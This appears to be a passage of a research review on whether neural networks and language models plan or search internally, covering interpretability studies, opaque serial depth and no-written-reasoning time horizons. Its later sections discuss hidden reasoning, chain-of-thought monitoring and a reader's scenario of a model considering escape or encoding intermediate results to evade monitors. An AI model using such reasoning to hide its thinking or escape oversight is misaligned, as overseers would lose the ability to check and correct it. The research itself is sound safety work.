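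The mixture also fits the prediction in *Clarifying mesa-optimization* that networks trained on chess would not solve it by applying one procedure over and over.

### Finished networks and missing comparisons

The Leela studies examined networks after training, so they show that look-ahead can arise but not which training condition caused it. Several are plausible, since Leela is large, has 15 layers, and trained on a great variety of positions. Its feedback also came from a tree search, so the target for each move already reflected events many moves later.

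The weak network in Jenner and colleagues' study doesn't provide a comparison of sizes, because it has a different design and they used it to choose puzzles without looking for future moves inside it. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in every Leela network they checked, with widths from 256 to 768 and either 10 or 15 layers, but tested only one for look-ahead.

Other studies have followed networks through training without testing for look-ahead. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used probes to track when human chess concepts appear during training and in which layers. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) did similar work on AlphaZero in 9×9 Hex, for both short-term and long-term concepts. Neither study provides evidence comparable to the Sokoban checkpoints, in which readable plans and the benefit from thinking steps grew together.

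*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) varied the skill of Maia-3, an eight-layer chess network, without changing its weights. Maia-3 imitates human players at an Elo rating given as input. Litman switched off each attention head in turn and calculated the average depth of the heads that affected a move. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, this average increased by 0.88 layers for knight moves that attack the king and queen at once.

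The other results don't support interpreting this shift as deeper planning at higher skill. The average also moved deeper for blunders, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers. Litman then compared winning moves with the best other move in the same position. The extra shift was 0.15 layers for checkmates in one move, 0.10 for two and 0.12 for three, with overlapping margins of error, so it did not grow with the lookahead that a position required.

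A direct experiment would train the same architecture twice on the same positions, once to match the results of a tree search and once to match human moves, and then repeat the patching tests on both networks. If only the network trained on search results used future moves, the difference in training targets would be the likely cause. Researchers could study the effects of size and training time without training new networks, because Ruoss and colleagues released their networks' weights and Jones released the Hex models.

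## Planning inside language models of increasing size

Developers release language models in families of several sizes, so researchers can compare small and large models without training any themselves. Hanna and Ameisen did this with Alibaba's Qwen-3 family. They examined the internals of models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, and tested only the behaviour of a 32-billion-weight model.

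### Two conditions for latent planning

Hanna and Ameisen count a case as latent planning only if the model's activations represent a future word or concept. That representation must cause the model to write the word at some point after the next token, which they call forward planning, and to write earlier words that suit the planned one, which they call backward planning.

A model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This meets the first condition but probably not the second, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

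A good test of planning needs an early word whose form depends on a later one. In the main task, the model completes sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the article should be "an" because the noun is "accountant". In another task, 4 of 5 dogs leave, and the model has to write "is" rather than "are" because the number that follows is "1".

### From "accountant" to "an"

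To trace the computation, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express part of each layer's computation as a small number of active features. In the 14-billion-weight model, the accountant example works like this:

1. The description of the job activates features for accounting and accountants.
2. These activate features that favour writing a word that starts with "acc".
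3. Those in turn activate features that favour "an" as the next word.
4. The model writes "an", and in the following forward passes it writes "accountant".

When a model had correctly written "an", setting the features for the planned noun to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had failed to write "an" where it was needed, raising those features to five times their usual strength made "an" much more likely, but amplifying random features did not help. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", probably because "a" is more common and models write it by default.

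Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features favour "an" directly, with no steps in between, by amplifying them while freezing all the other features. The effect was much weaker with the others frozen, so the intermediate features matter. One could also object that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word. They reply that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left". That is reasonable, although "there is 1" is also a common phrase.

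### Results by size

The table combines their results with the layer counts that Qwen (2025) gives in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*.

| Weights | Layers | "An" where needed | "Is" where needed | Features for the planned noun in "an" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | 28 | Never | Rarely or never | Seldom active |
| 4 billion | 36 | Sometimes | Just below chance | Far fewer when the model fails |
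| 8 billion | 36 | More often | Always | Far fewer when the model fails |
| 14 billion | 40 | Over 80% | Always | Many, whether or not it fails |

The small models' errors with "is" come from choosing the wrong verb, as in "there are 1 dog", not from bad arithmetic. Every model gave the right number when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb. The 4- and 8-billion-weight models have what Hanna and Ameisen call nascent mechanisms. Amplifying the planned noun's features helps these models, but those features often don't become active on their own.

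Planning did not carry over to every similar task. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no model chose the less common "la" in more than 60% of the cases that required it, and few planning features were active. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models acquire planning piecemeal, starting with the cases that matter most for predicting text.

### What else changes with size

The three levels of success with "an" match the three numbers of layers, so the extra layers could explain part of the improvement. Something else must also matter, because the 8-billion-weight model did better than the 4-billion-weight model, which has the same number of layers.

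The amount of training text is also an unlikely explanation, since Qwen trained every size on about 36 trillion tokens. Later training did differ, because Qwen's smaller models learned partly through distillation, in which a small model imitates a larger one. Hanna and Ameisen also tested base models, which had not yet gone through this later training. These also improved with size on "an", so distillation doesn't explain the improvement.

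Size alone was not enough for models to write "is" reliably. Only the models with later training learned to do so, even though the base models could do the subtraction. Hanna and Ameisen attribute the difference to the emphasis on mathematics in later training.

They also suggest a reason why ordinary training gives models little pressure to plan. A model that fails to predict "an" still receives the correct "an" before it predicts "accountant", so its mistake does not make the next prediction harder. In reinforcement learning on its own text, the model would have to continue from its mistakes, which might favour planning more strongly. Nobody has tested this by training the same model both ways and comparing the circuits.

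There is also only one model of each size. The experiments with many seeds showed that a single run per size can make a gradual change in the odds of success look like a threshold.

### Rhyming couplets

Writing a rhyme requires planning further ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like", which leads into the comparison. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

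Lindsey and colleagues also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. One line became "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green". This is good evidence for both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, but it doesn't show how often the model plans. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their method missed some.

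Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen-3. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of couplets with a perfect rhyme, but it wrote most of the second line without using the rhyme. Near the end of that line, it attended to the end of the first line and retrieved the sound it had to match.

The researchers then replaced the features for one rhyme sound with those for another at the end of the first line. The two largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which meets the forward condition. To test the backward condition, the researchers removed the last word of each new line and let the model, still steered, fill it in. The model was no more likely to produce the new rhyme from the new line than from the original one, so steering had not led it to write earlier words that set up the rhyme. This test may underestimate planning, because the rule for finding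 rhyme features missed some of them and because steering during the final step could hide a small contribution from the earlier words.

For some couplets, the models did have features for a specific word that they had not yet written. Hanna and Ameisen amplified these features while the models continued children's stories. With the "night" feature amplified, a sentence about a girl who saw a cat ended "in the night". Even in the 14-billion-weight model, at most 10% of the outputs contained the target word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to fit it.

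In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) concluded instead that such planning is universal in models with at least a billion weights. They tested 23 open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. After a model completed a couplet, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, even though its only clue was the rest of the second line. When they steered the models toward a different rhyme, the resulting lines led to that rhyme at similar rates.

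The two studies are compatible if models adapt only the last few words. For example, the words "in the" near the end of a line already make "night" likely. In one Gemma model, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry information about the rhyme to later words, which usually mattered only toward the end of the line. They also found weaker planning in smaller models, so the disagreement is mostly about how much adaptation is enough to count as planning.

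### Where the rhyme is stored

A model could select a rhyme at the line break, or it could keep using the earlier word it has to rhyme with. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested 14 models from the same three families, with up to 70 billion weights. Linear probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and were more accurate in larger models. But replacing those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme had almost no effect in 13 of the 14 models.

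The table shows how often replacing the activations in every layer produced the other poem's rhyme, for eight of the models.

| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3, 1 billion | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85% | 67% |
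| Llama-3, 1 billion | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75% | 2% |

In the 27-billion-weight Gemma model, the information moves from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30. Five attention heads account for most of this transfer. Replacing only what passes through them changed the rhyme in 57% of cases, compared with 63% for replacing all the activations at the line break in the best single layer.

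Size can't be the only cause, because the 70-billion-weight Llama model showed no such transfer. Maar and colleagues could also strongly steer rhymes from the line break in Gemma2 9B, which is older and smaller than the 12-billion-weight Gemma-3 model where this failed. Something about how Google designed or trained particular models seems to matter more, but neither study identifies it.

The transfer is also limited evidence of planning, because a model that copied the sound "-ight" to the line break without choosing a word would pass the same test. Ma and Rui measured only whether the final rhyme changed, so their experiment tests forward planning but not backward planning.

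### Choosing a word and comparing alternatives

Choosing a word in advance is much easier than search. In the accountant example, the description determines the noun and a grammatical rule determines the article. The model plans only slightly beyond the next word and has no alternatives to compare.

In some tasks the prompt supplies the target word, so the model has to arrange earlier words around it but doesn't have to choose it. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes a model that has to write a sentence of a given length ending in a given word, such as "telescope". When the requested length was below 11 words, its sentences almost always had exactly that length.

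Claude's rhyme planning comes closer to search because the model represents two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", at once. But both words rhyme with "grab it", and the model may just use whichever feature is stronger. Lindsey and colleagues did not show that the model works out what line each word would allow and compares those lines. A researcher could test for this by adding a requirement that rules out one candidate, such as a ban on animals, and checking whether that word's feature fades before the model starts the line.

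Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained transformers to find paths and found that the models carried information about correct routes they didn't take. This signal was weaker on longer paths, where search would be most useful. With ordinary next-token training, it was 7.6 times as strong as the signal for unrelated routes when paths were shorter, but only 1.45 times as strong when they were longer.

### How much depth larger models use

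Larger models usually have more layers. They could in principle search further ahead if they used these layers to carry out more successive steps in one forward pass, but they may not use them this way. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*) skipped individual layers in a 70-billion-weight Llama model while it processed maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half changed the current prediction but hardly affected later tokens. The model did not use deeper layers for harder problems or for questions with more reasoning steps.

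Csordás and colleagues also compared a shallow Qwen model with a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that extra layers probably reduce errors by averaging many similar estimates.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang varied size more systematically in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025). They located the layer where a model stops mostly erasing earlier information and starts strengthening what is there. On school maths problems, this point came 75% of the way through a Qwen-2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights and 73% of the way through one with 32 billion. The larger model had more layers before that point, 47 compared with 21, but they made up about the same share of its depth.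 Models trained to write long chains of thought did not use a larger share either. This would help explain why much larger models gained so few steps on star graphs.

Language models may use their layers differently when they work as agents. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (Cui and Luo, 2026) examined models that use tools over several turns to do research, write code or analyse tables. In the first turn of a coding task, skipping the middle and later layers of a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model had little effect on later predictions, but by the fourth turn many of those layers mattered. The same pattern appeared in the research and table tasks, and in a model from another family.

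However, the transcript gets longer with every turn, and one of Cui and Luo's main measures is the largest effect at any position. A longer transcript has more positions where a large value could occur, so length alone could produce part of the increase. They did not compare the agents' transcripts with equally long text that requires no planning, and they did not vary model size. Even if later turns do need more layers, the model may be using them to track tool results and correct earlier mistakes, neither of which requires comparing future actions.

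## Whether small-scale results predict frontier language models

Most of the networks in these experiments are tiny compared with frontier language models, the most capable models of their day, and are trained on a single kind of puzzle. Researchers still draw conclusions from them about much larger models. Saparov and colleagues, for example, concluded from experiments on random graphs that making transformers larger will not lead to robust search. Whether such a conclusion holds depends on which aspect of the small-scale results is supposed to apply to larger models.

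### Mechanisms, ceilings and directions

A small model's mechanism carries over if a large model solves the problem by the same internal procedure, such as merging sets of reachable points. To confirm this, researchers would have to find the procedure in the large model's activations. The Qwen-3 circuits that produce "an" before "accountant" don't merge sets this way, but they are little evidence of how a large model would find a route, because they don't search for routes.

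A ceiling measured in these experiments, such as the depth of five at which GPT-4o stopped learning star graphs, is unlikely to apply unchanged to a frontier model. It depends on everything the experimenters held fixed, including the number of layers, the amount of training and the absence of easier problems. In the study that tested GPT-4o, a small transformer's ceiling doubled from three steps to six when it first learned to write the steps out.

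The most modest claim is that a training condition helps or hurts learning. For example, mixing easy problems with hard ones might make long procedures easier to learn in a frontier model too, even if all the numbers were different. But even the direction of an effect may not carry over between settings. More levels helped Sokoban agents on new levels, while more photographs did almost nothing for sliding-puzzle agents on new photographs. To test a direction properly, a developer would have to train a frontier model twice with one condition changed, then look for planning inside both versions.

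### Opaque serial depth

The best argument that small-scale results transfer to frontier models is that small and large transformers can both fit only a limited number of dependent steps into one forward pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a measure of this limit. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an interpretable step, such as a written token.

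Depth here is the number of steps a network takes when it is broken into simple operations with at most two inputs, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Operations that can run side by side count as one step. Multiplying a thousand pairs of numbers has a depth of 1, while adding up n numbers has a depth of about log₂ n, because the network can add the numbers in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, until one is left.

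Their small example has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

- The first layer multiplies the input by its weights and applies a threshold function, for a depth of 2.
- The second layer multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the threshold function, for a depth of 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, for a depth of 1 + 2 = 3.

The total is 9, which is an upper bound on the true depth. The true depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, and that circuit is usually impossible to find. The size limit matters because an enormous lookup table could compute any function with little depth.

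The table gives the upper bounds for Google's open Gemma 3 models at their longest inputs.

| Weights | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4,490 |
| 4 billion | 6,206 |
| 12 billion | 8,754 |
| 27 billion | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives an approximate formula for a standard transformer in its own version of the measure, which also appears in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026):

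depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ length + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. A made-up model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and an input of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling its width adds only 400, whereas doubling its layers adds another 8,600. Among open models that reason in text, Redwood Research found none with a depth above 17,000.

Researchers can calculate this limit before training, and it applies whatever the model learns. But a depth of 8,600 does not mean 8,600 planning steps, because a single layer uses dozens of elementary operations. The measure can also overcount. Redwood Research attributes the high figure for one DeepSeek model to a flaw in the definition, which counts long chains of operations in full even when each operation takes very little compute.

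Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. They base this on a result about Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing actions whose outcomes are partly random. If widely believed conjectures are true, shallow circuits can't solve every such planning problem efficiently. This result concerns the hardest cases as problems grow, so it doesn't predict how a particular model will do on an ordinary problem. Some kinds of search, such as path merging, also need little depth.

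Every transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do without writing out intermediate steps. But this doesn't explain the performance limits in the small experiments, because those networks mostly had enough layers for the search procedure and training failed to find it.

### How far ahead models compute while they write

Large models also fail at some of the same kinds of task as small ones when they can't write out their reasoning. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model that they had trained with reinforcement learning on their own tasks. In one task, the links in a list form either one large loop or two loops of half the size, and the model has to determine whether two points are on the same loop. In another, called parity, it has to determine whether a digit appears an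 even or odd number of times. Without written reasoning, accuracy on both tasks was close to chance.

They then let the models write and applied a probe called Tele-Lens, a small trained network that uses the activations at one position to predict later words, the total length of the reasoning or the final answer. If a model had a complete plan when it began to write, the probe should have been able to predict the answer early.

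On the parity task, where guessing gives 50%, the probe's accuracy stayed near 50% while the model counted the digits, then passed 90% once it had counted the last one. On the loop task, the answer became readable only after the model had written out a complete path or loop. Predictions of later words were less accurate the further ahead those words were, and Xu, Yu and colleagues found no reliable sign that the models contained information about how long their reasoning would be.

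On easier questions, by contrast, the probe could often detect a rough version of the answer at the start. Skipping the written reasoning when this early signal was strong eliminated it for 16.2% of common-sense questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. Xu, Yu and colleagues interpret the signal as pattern matching because it is less precise than a worked-out plan.

This is good evidence that the models did not compute these answers long before writing them, but weaker evidence about what they could compute. A model that is about to count the digits in writing gains little by counting them internally first. On several tasks, the early signal was less accurate than the answers the same model gave when it had to reply immediately. The probe may also have missed information stored in a form it could not detect.

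### Time horizons for unwritten reasoning

A different approach is to forbid written reasoning and see how hard a problem a model can still solve. *Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, tested 14 models this way, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, knowledge, tool use and safety-related reasoning. They summarise the paper in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

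They measured difficulty by how long a person would need with a calculator, pencil and paper. Some of these times come from existing data or small trials, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. For each model, they fitted the curve

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a ln t + b)),

where p is the chance of a correct answer, t is the human time, and a and b are fitted numbers. The model's time horizon is the value of t at which p is 50%.

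GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and the horizon doubled every 373 days across all the models, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days. Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by the fewest tokens that an older reasoning model, o3-mini, needed to write before a correct answer. GPT-5.5 reached about 1,500 tokens on that scale, and the doubling time was 437 days. The horizon for software tasks with written reasoning has doubled about twice as fast. They attribute the difference to the period after GPT-4, when most progress came from reasoning that models write out.

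A question that takes a person three minutes doesn't necessarily require a model to do three minutes' worth of internal deliberation, because the person may spend most of that time on arithmetic or on remembering a fact, which a model can do in a few layers. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some questions test recall. But they also call their figures a lower bound, because reasoning models aren't trained to answer at once, and forcing them to do so may hide some of their ability.

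### GPT-6 Astra

The same research group tested a newer model in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The June paper had extrapolated a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

The estimate depends heavily on an assumption about how Astra would perform on imaginary benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 real benchmarks, so too few questions were hard enough to show the limit of its ability. A direct fit to the short-answer benchmarks gave an estimate of 2.5 hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that take people from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes. With one imaginary benchmark instead of ten, the typical estimate was over an hour.

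The assumption matters less if we require 80% success instead of 50%. The tasks Astra completes 80% of the time take a person about 1 minute when the imaginary benchmarks are left out and 1.5 minutes when they are included. Success falls so gradually as tasks get longer that a model can have a long 50% horizon and still be unreliable on tasks that take a person two minutes.

The raw scores don't depend on the assumption at all. The table gives the percentage of answers each model got right without written reasoning.

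| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (finding the rule behind a pattern) | 1 | 55 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Tower of London (moving balls between pegs) | 37 | 70 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (number grids with arithmetic clues) | 3 | 15 |

Part of the improvement may come from a new prompt, which told Astra to answer from immediate recall and helped it comply, but the prompt is unlikely to explain gains of more than 50 points. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without an error, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that frontier models can manage only a handful of dependent steps.

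But following a chain isn't search, because each lookup leads to only one place. The Tower of London and chess results are closer to planning, but better heuristics could also have produced them, as with the chess networks that play without a search program. Among the puzzles, Astra improved least on Sudoku, crosswords and KenKen, which often require a solver to reconcile many constraints. We can't tell from the scores alone whether Astra compares alternatives internally.

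### Recalling two and three facts in a row

Chains are harder when the model has to recall the facts itself. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86, and then that element 86 is radon. Greenblatt chose questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, and avoided pairs of facts that a model might have memorised together.

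Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones. Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and the older GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-step questions, no model did clearly better than chance. Opus 4 beat the newer Opus 4.5. There is a small chance that the Gemini figures are too high, because Google doesn't let users switch off that model's reasoning and Greenblatt had to use a workaround.

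The limit depends on the type of step. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-step problem correctly and over 75% of four-step problems. A likely reason is that transformers can't reuse the same subroutine across layers, so a fact stored in the early layers may be out of reach by the time the model has computed which fact it needs.

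Meaningless extra text also helped. Adding the numbers 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step ones. Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 points with 500 filler tokens. By the formula above, a longer input adds very little serial depth, so the benefit probably comes from more parallel computation. A model's performance without written reasoning therefore depends on more than how many steps it can take in sequence.

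### Whether scale helps

These results contradict the broad claim that larger models get little better at reasoning without writing out the steps, but not the narrower findings behind it, which came from experiments that enlarged the network while keeping the task the same. GPT-2 and Astra differ in data, training methods and design as well as size, so the trend between them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

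*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), from OpenAI, comes closer to separating the causes. It reports that unwritten reasoning improves with some architectural changes and when the base model has lower perplexity, meaning that it predicts text better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity is associated with better unwritten reasoning.

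Developers usually lower perplexity by using larger models and more text, so this is some evidence that scale helps. But better data can also lower perplexity, and a model that knows more facts will both predict text better and answer more questions at once. A fairer test of the small experiments would compare base models of several sizes, trained on the same text, on problems that require lookahead but little knowledge.

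The role of architecture is disputed in Astra's case. Journalists reported that Astra runs the same layers repeatedly, a design known as recurrent depth or a looped transformer. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) describes the worry that its reasoning will become harder to read. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026). Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause of Astra's less informative written reasoning.

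In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) rejects hidden reasoning through looping as the explanation for Astra's shorter written reasoning. Raschka argues that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs less written reasoning, whatever its architecture. This argument accounts for the shorter reasoning better than for Astra's large gains when it writes no reasoning.

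Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in September 2026 that the computation graphs of its most advanced models, including Astra, are less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026). That rules out a huge increase in depth but still allows a useful one. Redwood Research estimates that even doubling depth through looping would equal years of ordinary growth.

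If Astra does loop its layers, the small recurrent maze networks may be a better guide to it than small transformers with separate layers. The maze networks extrapolated far beyond their training mazes, but they did so with something like dead-end filling rather than search. A looped language model could likewise gain many internal steps without learning to search.

### Curricula, written reasoning and mixed training

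One argument against extrapolating to frontier models is that their training data differ. Ordinary text contains problems of many lengths, from one-step exercises to long proofs, whereas the star-graph experiments deliberately used problems of only one depth. A frontier model may therefore learn short procedures and extend them, as the networks trained on mixed lookaheads did. This would be a reason to doubt that the ceilings apply to frontier models, but it relies on another small-scale result, that training on easy problems helps networks learn harder ones.

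The failure of training on naive random graphs suggests caution about natural data. If text also consists mostly of easy problems with many surface clues, it may teach models good heuristics but only short searches. Whether it does depends on how often text contains problems that need long lookahead and have no shortcut, which can't be determined from the small experiments.

Frontier models can also write out their reasoning, so limits on a single forward pass don't prevent them from exploring options in text, as the Countdown networks did. The limits still matter for oversight. Davies and Bearman list a model's need to write out its reasoning as the first condition for monitoring that reasoning, and they note OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks Astra can do without writing "is greatly expanded".

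Frontier models also differ in being trained with reinforcement learning on many tasks, and the effect of this on internal planning is hard to predict. The Sokoban agents learned to plan through reinforcement learning, but they couldn't write out their plans. When a language model can earn the same reward with a written plan, training puts less pressure on it to plan internally. The model that Xu, Yu and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning became better at parity, but its answer still wasn't readable until it had counted the last digit. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. That could make hidden planning harder to notice even if the amount of internal computation stayed the same.

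### Long computation and goals of a model's own

We can't tell whether a model searches for ways to reach a goal of its own from how many steps it can compute internally. A model can follow ten lookups without steering toward any outcome across different situations. A model could also pursue an unwanted goal with very little internal search, by writing its plans down or following heuristics that happen to favour that goal.

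The toy experiments test whether a network searches for a way to reach a goal that the task supplies, such as the exit of a maze or the targets in Sokoban. Taufeeque and colleagues described one Sokoban network's internal objective as different from its reward, but that objective still involved putting boxes on targets. None of the experiments shows when a language model would acquire a goal that its developers did not intend, or whether it would use its internal computation to pursue one.

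The time horizons have the same limitation. Ward and colleagues say the horizons measure how much reasoning a model could plausibly do unseen, and don't claim that current models hide any reasoning. They think three minutes might be enough to decide whether to comply with a request or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not enough for complex, long-term plans to gain power.

Readers of the Astra estimate disagreed about what a longer horizon would change. One argued that even four minutes would let a model consider whether to escape and which harmless-looking actions would help, and that it could do this any number of times during a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too little for real long-term planning or for evading good monitors, if developers are moderately competent.

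Repetition helps less than the first reader suggests, at least in a standard transformer. What the model concludes in its top layers can get back to the bottom layers only through the tokens it writes. Ten four-minute thoughts therefore don't add up to one forty-minute thought unless the model writes down intermediate results, openly or in some coded form. A design that carries internal states from one token to the next would remove that restriction.

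To study goals directly, researchers would need a model whose training fits two different goals, like the agent rewarded for reaching doors that were always red. They could then test it in new situations where the two goals call for different actions and check which goal its internal plans serve. Good performance on longer chains of lookups or deeper star graphs would not answer that question.
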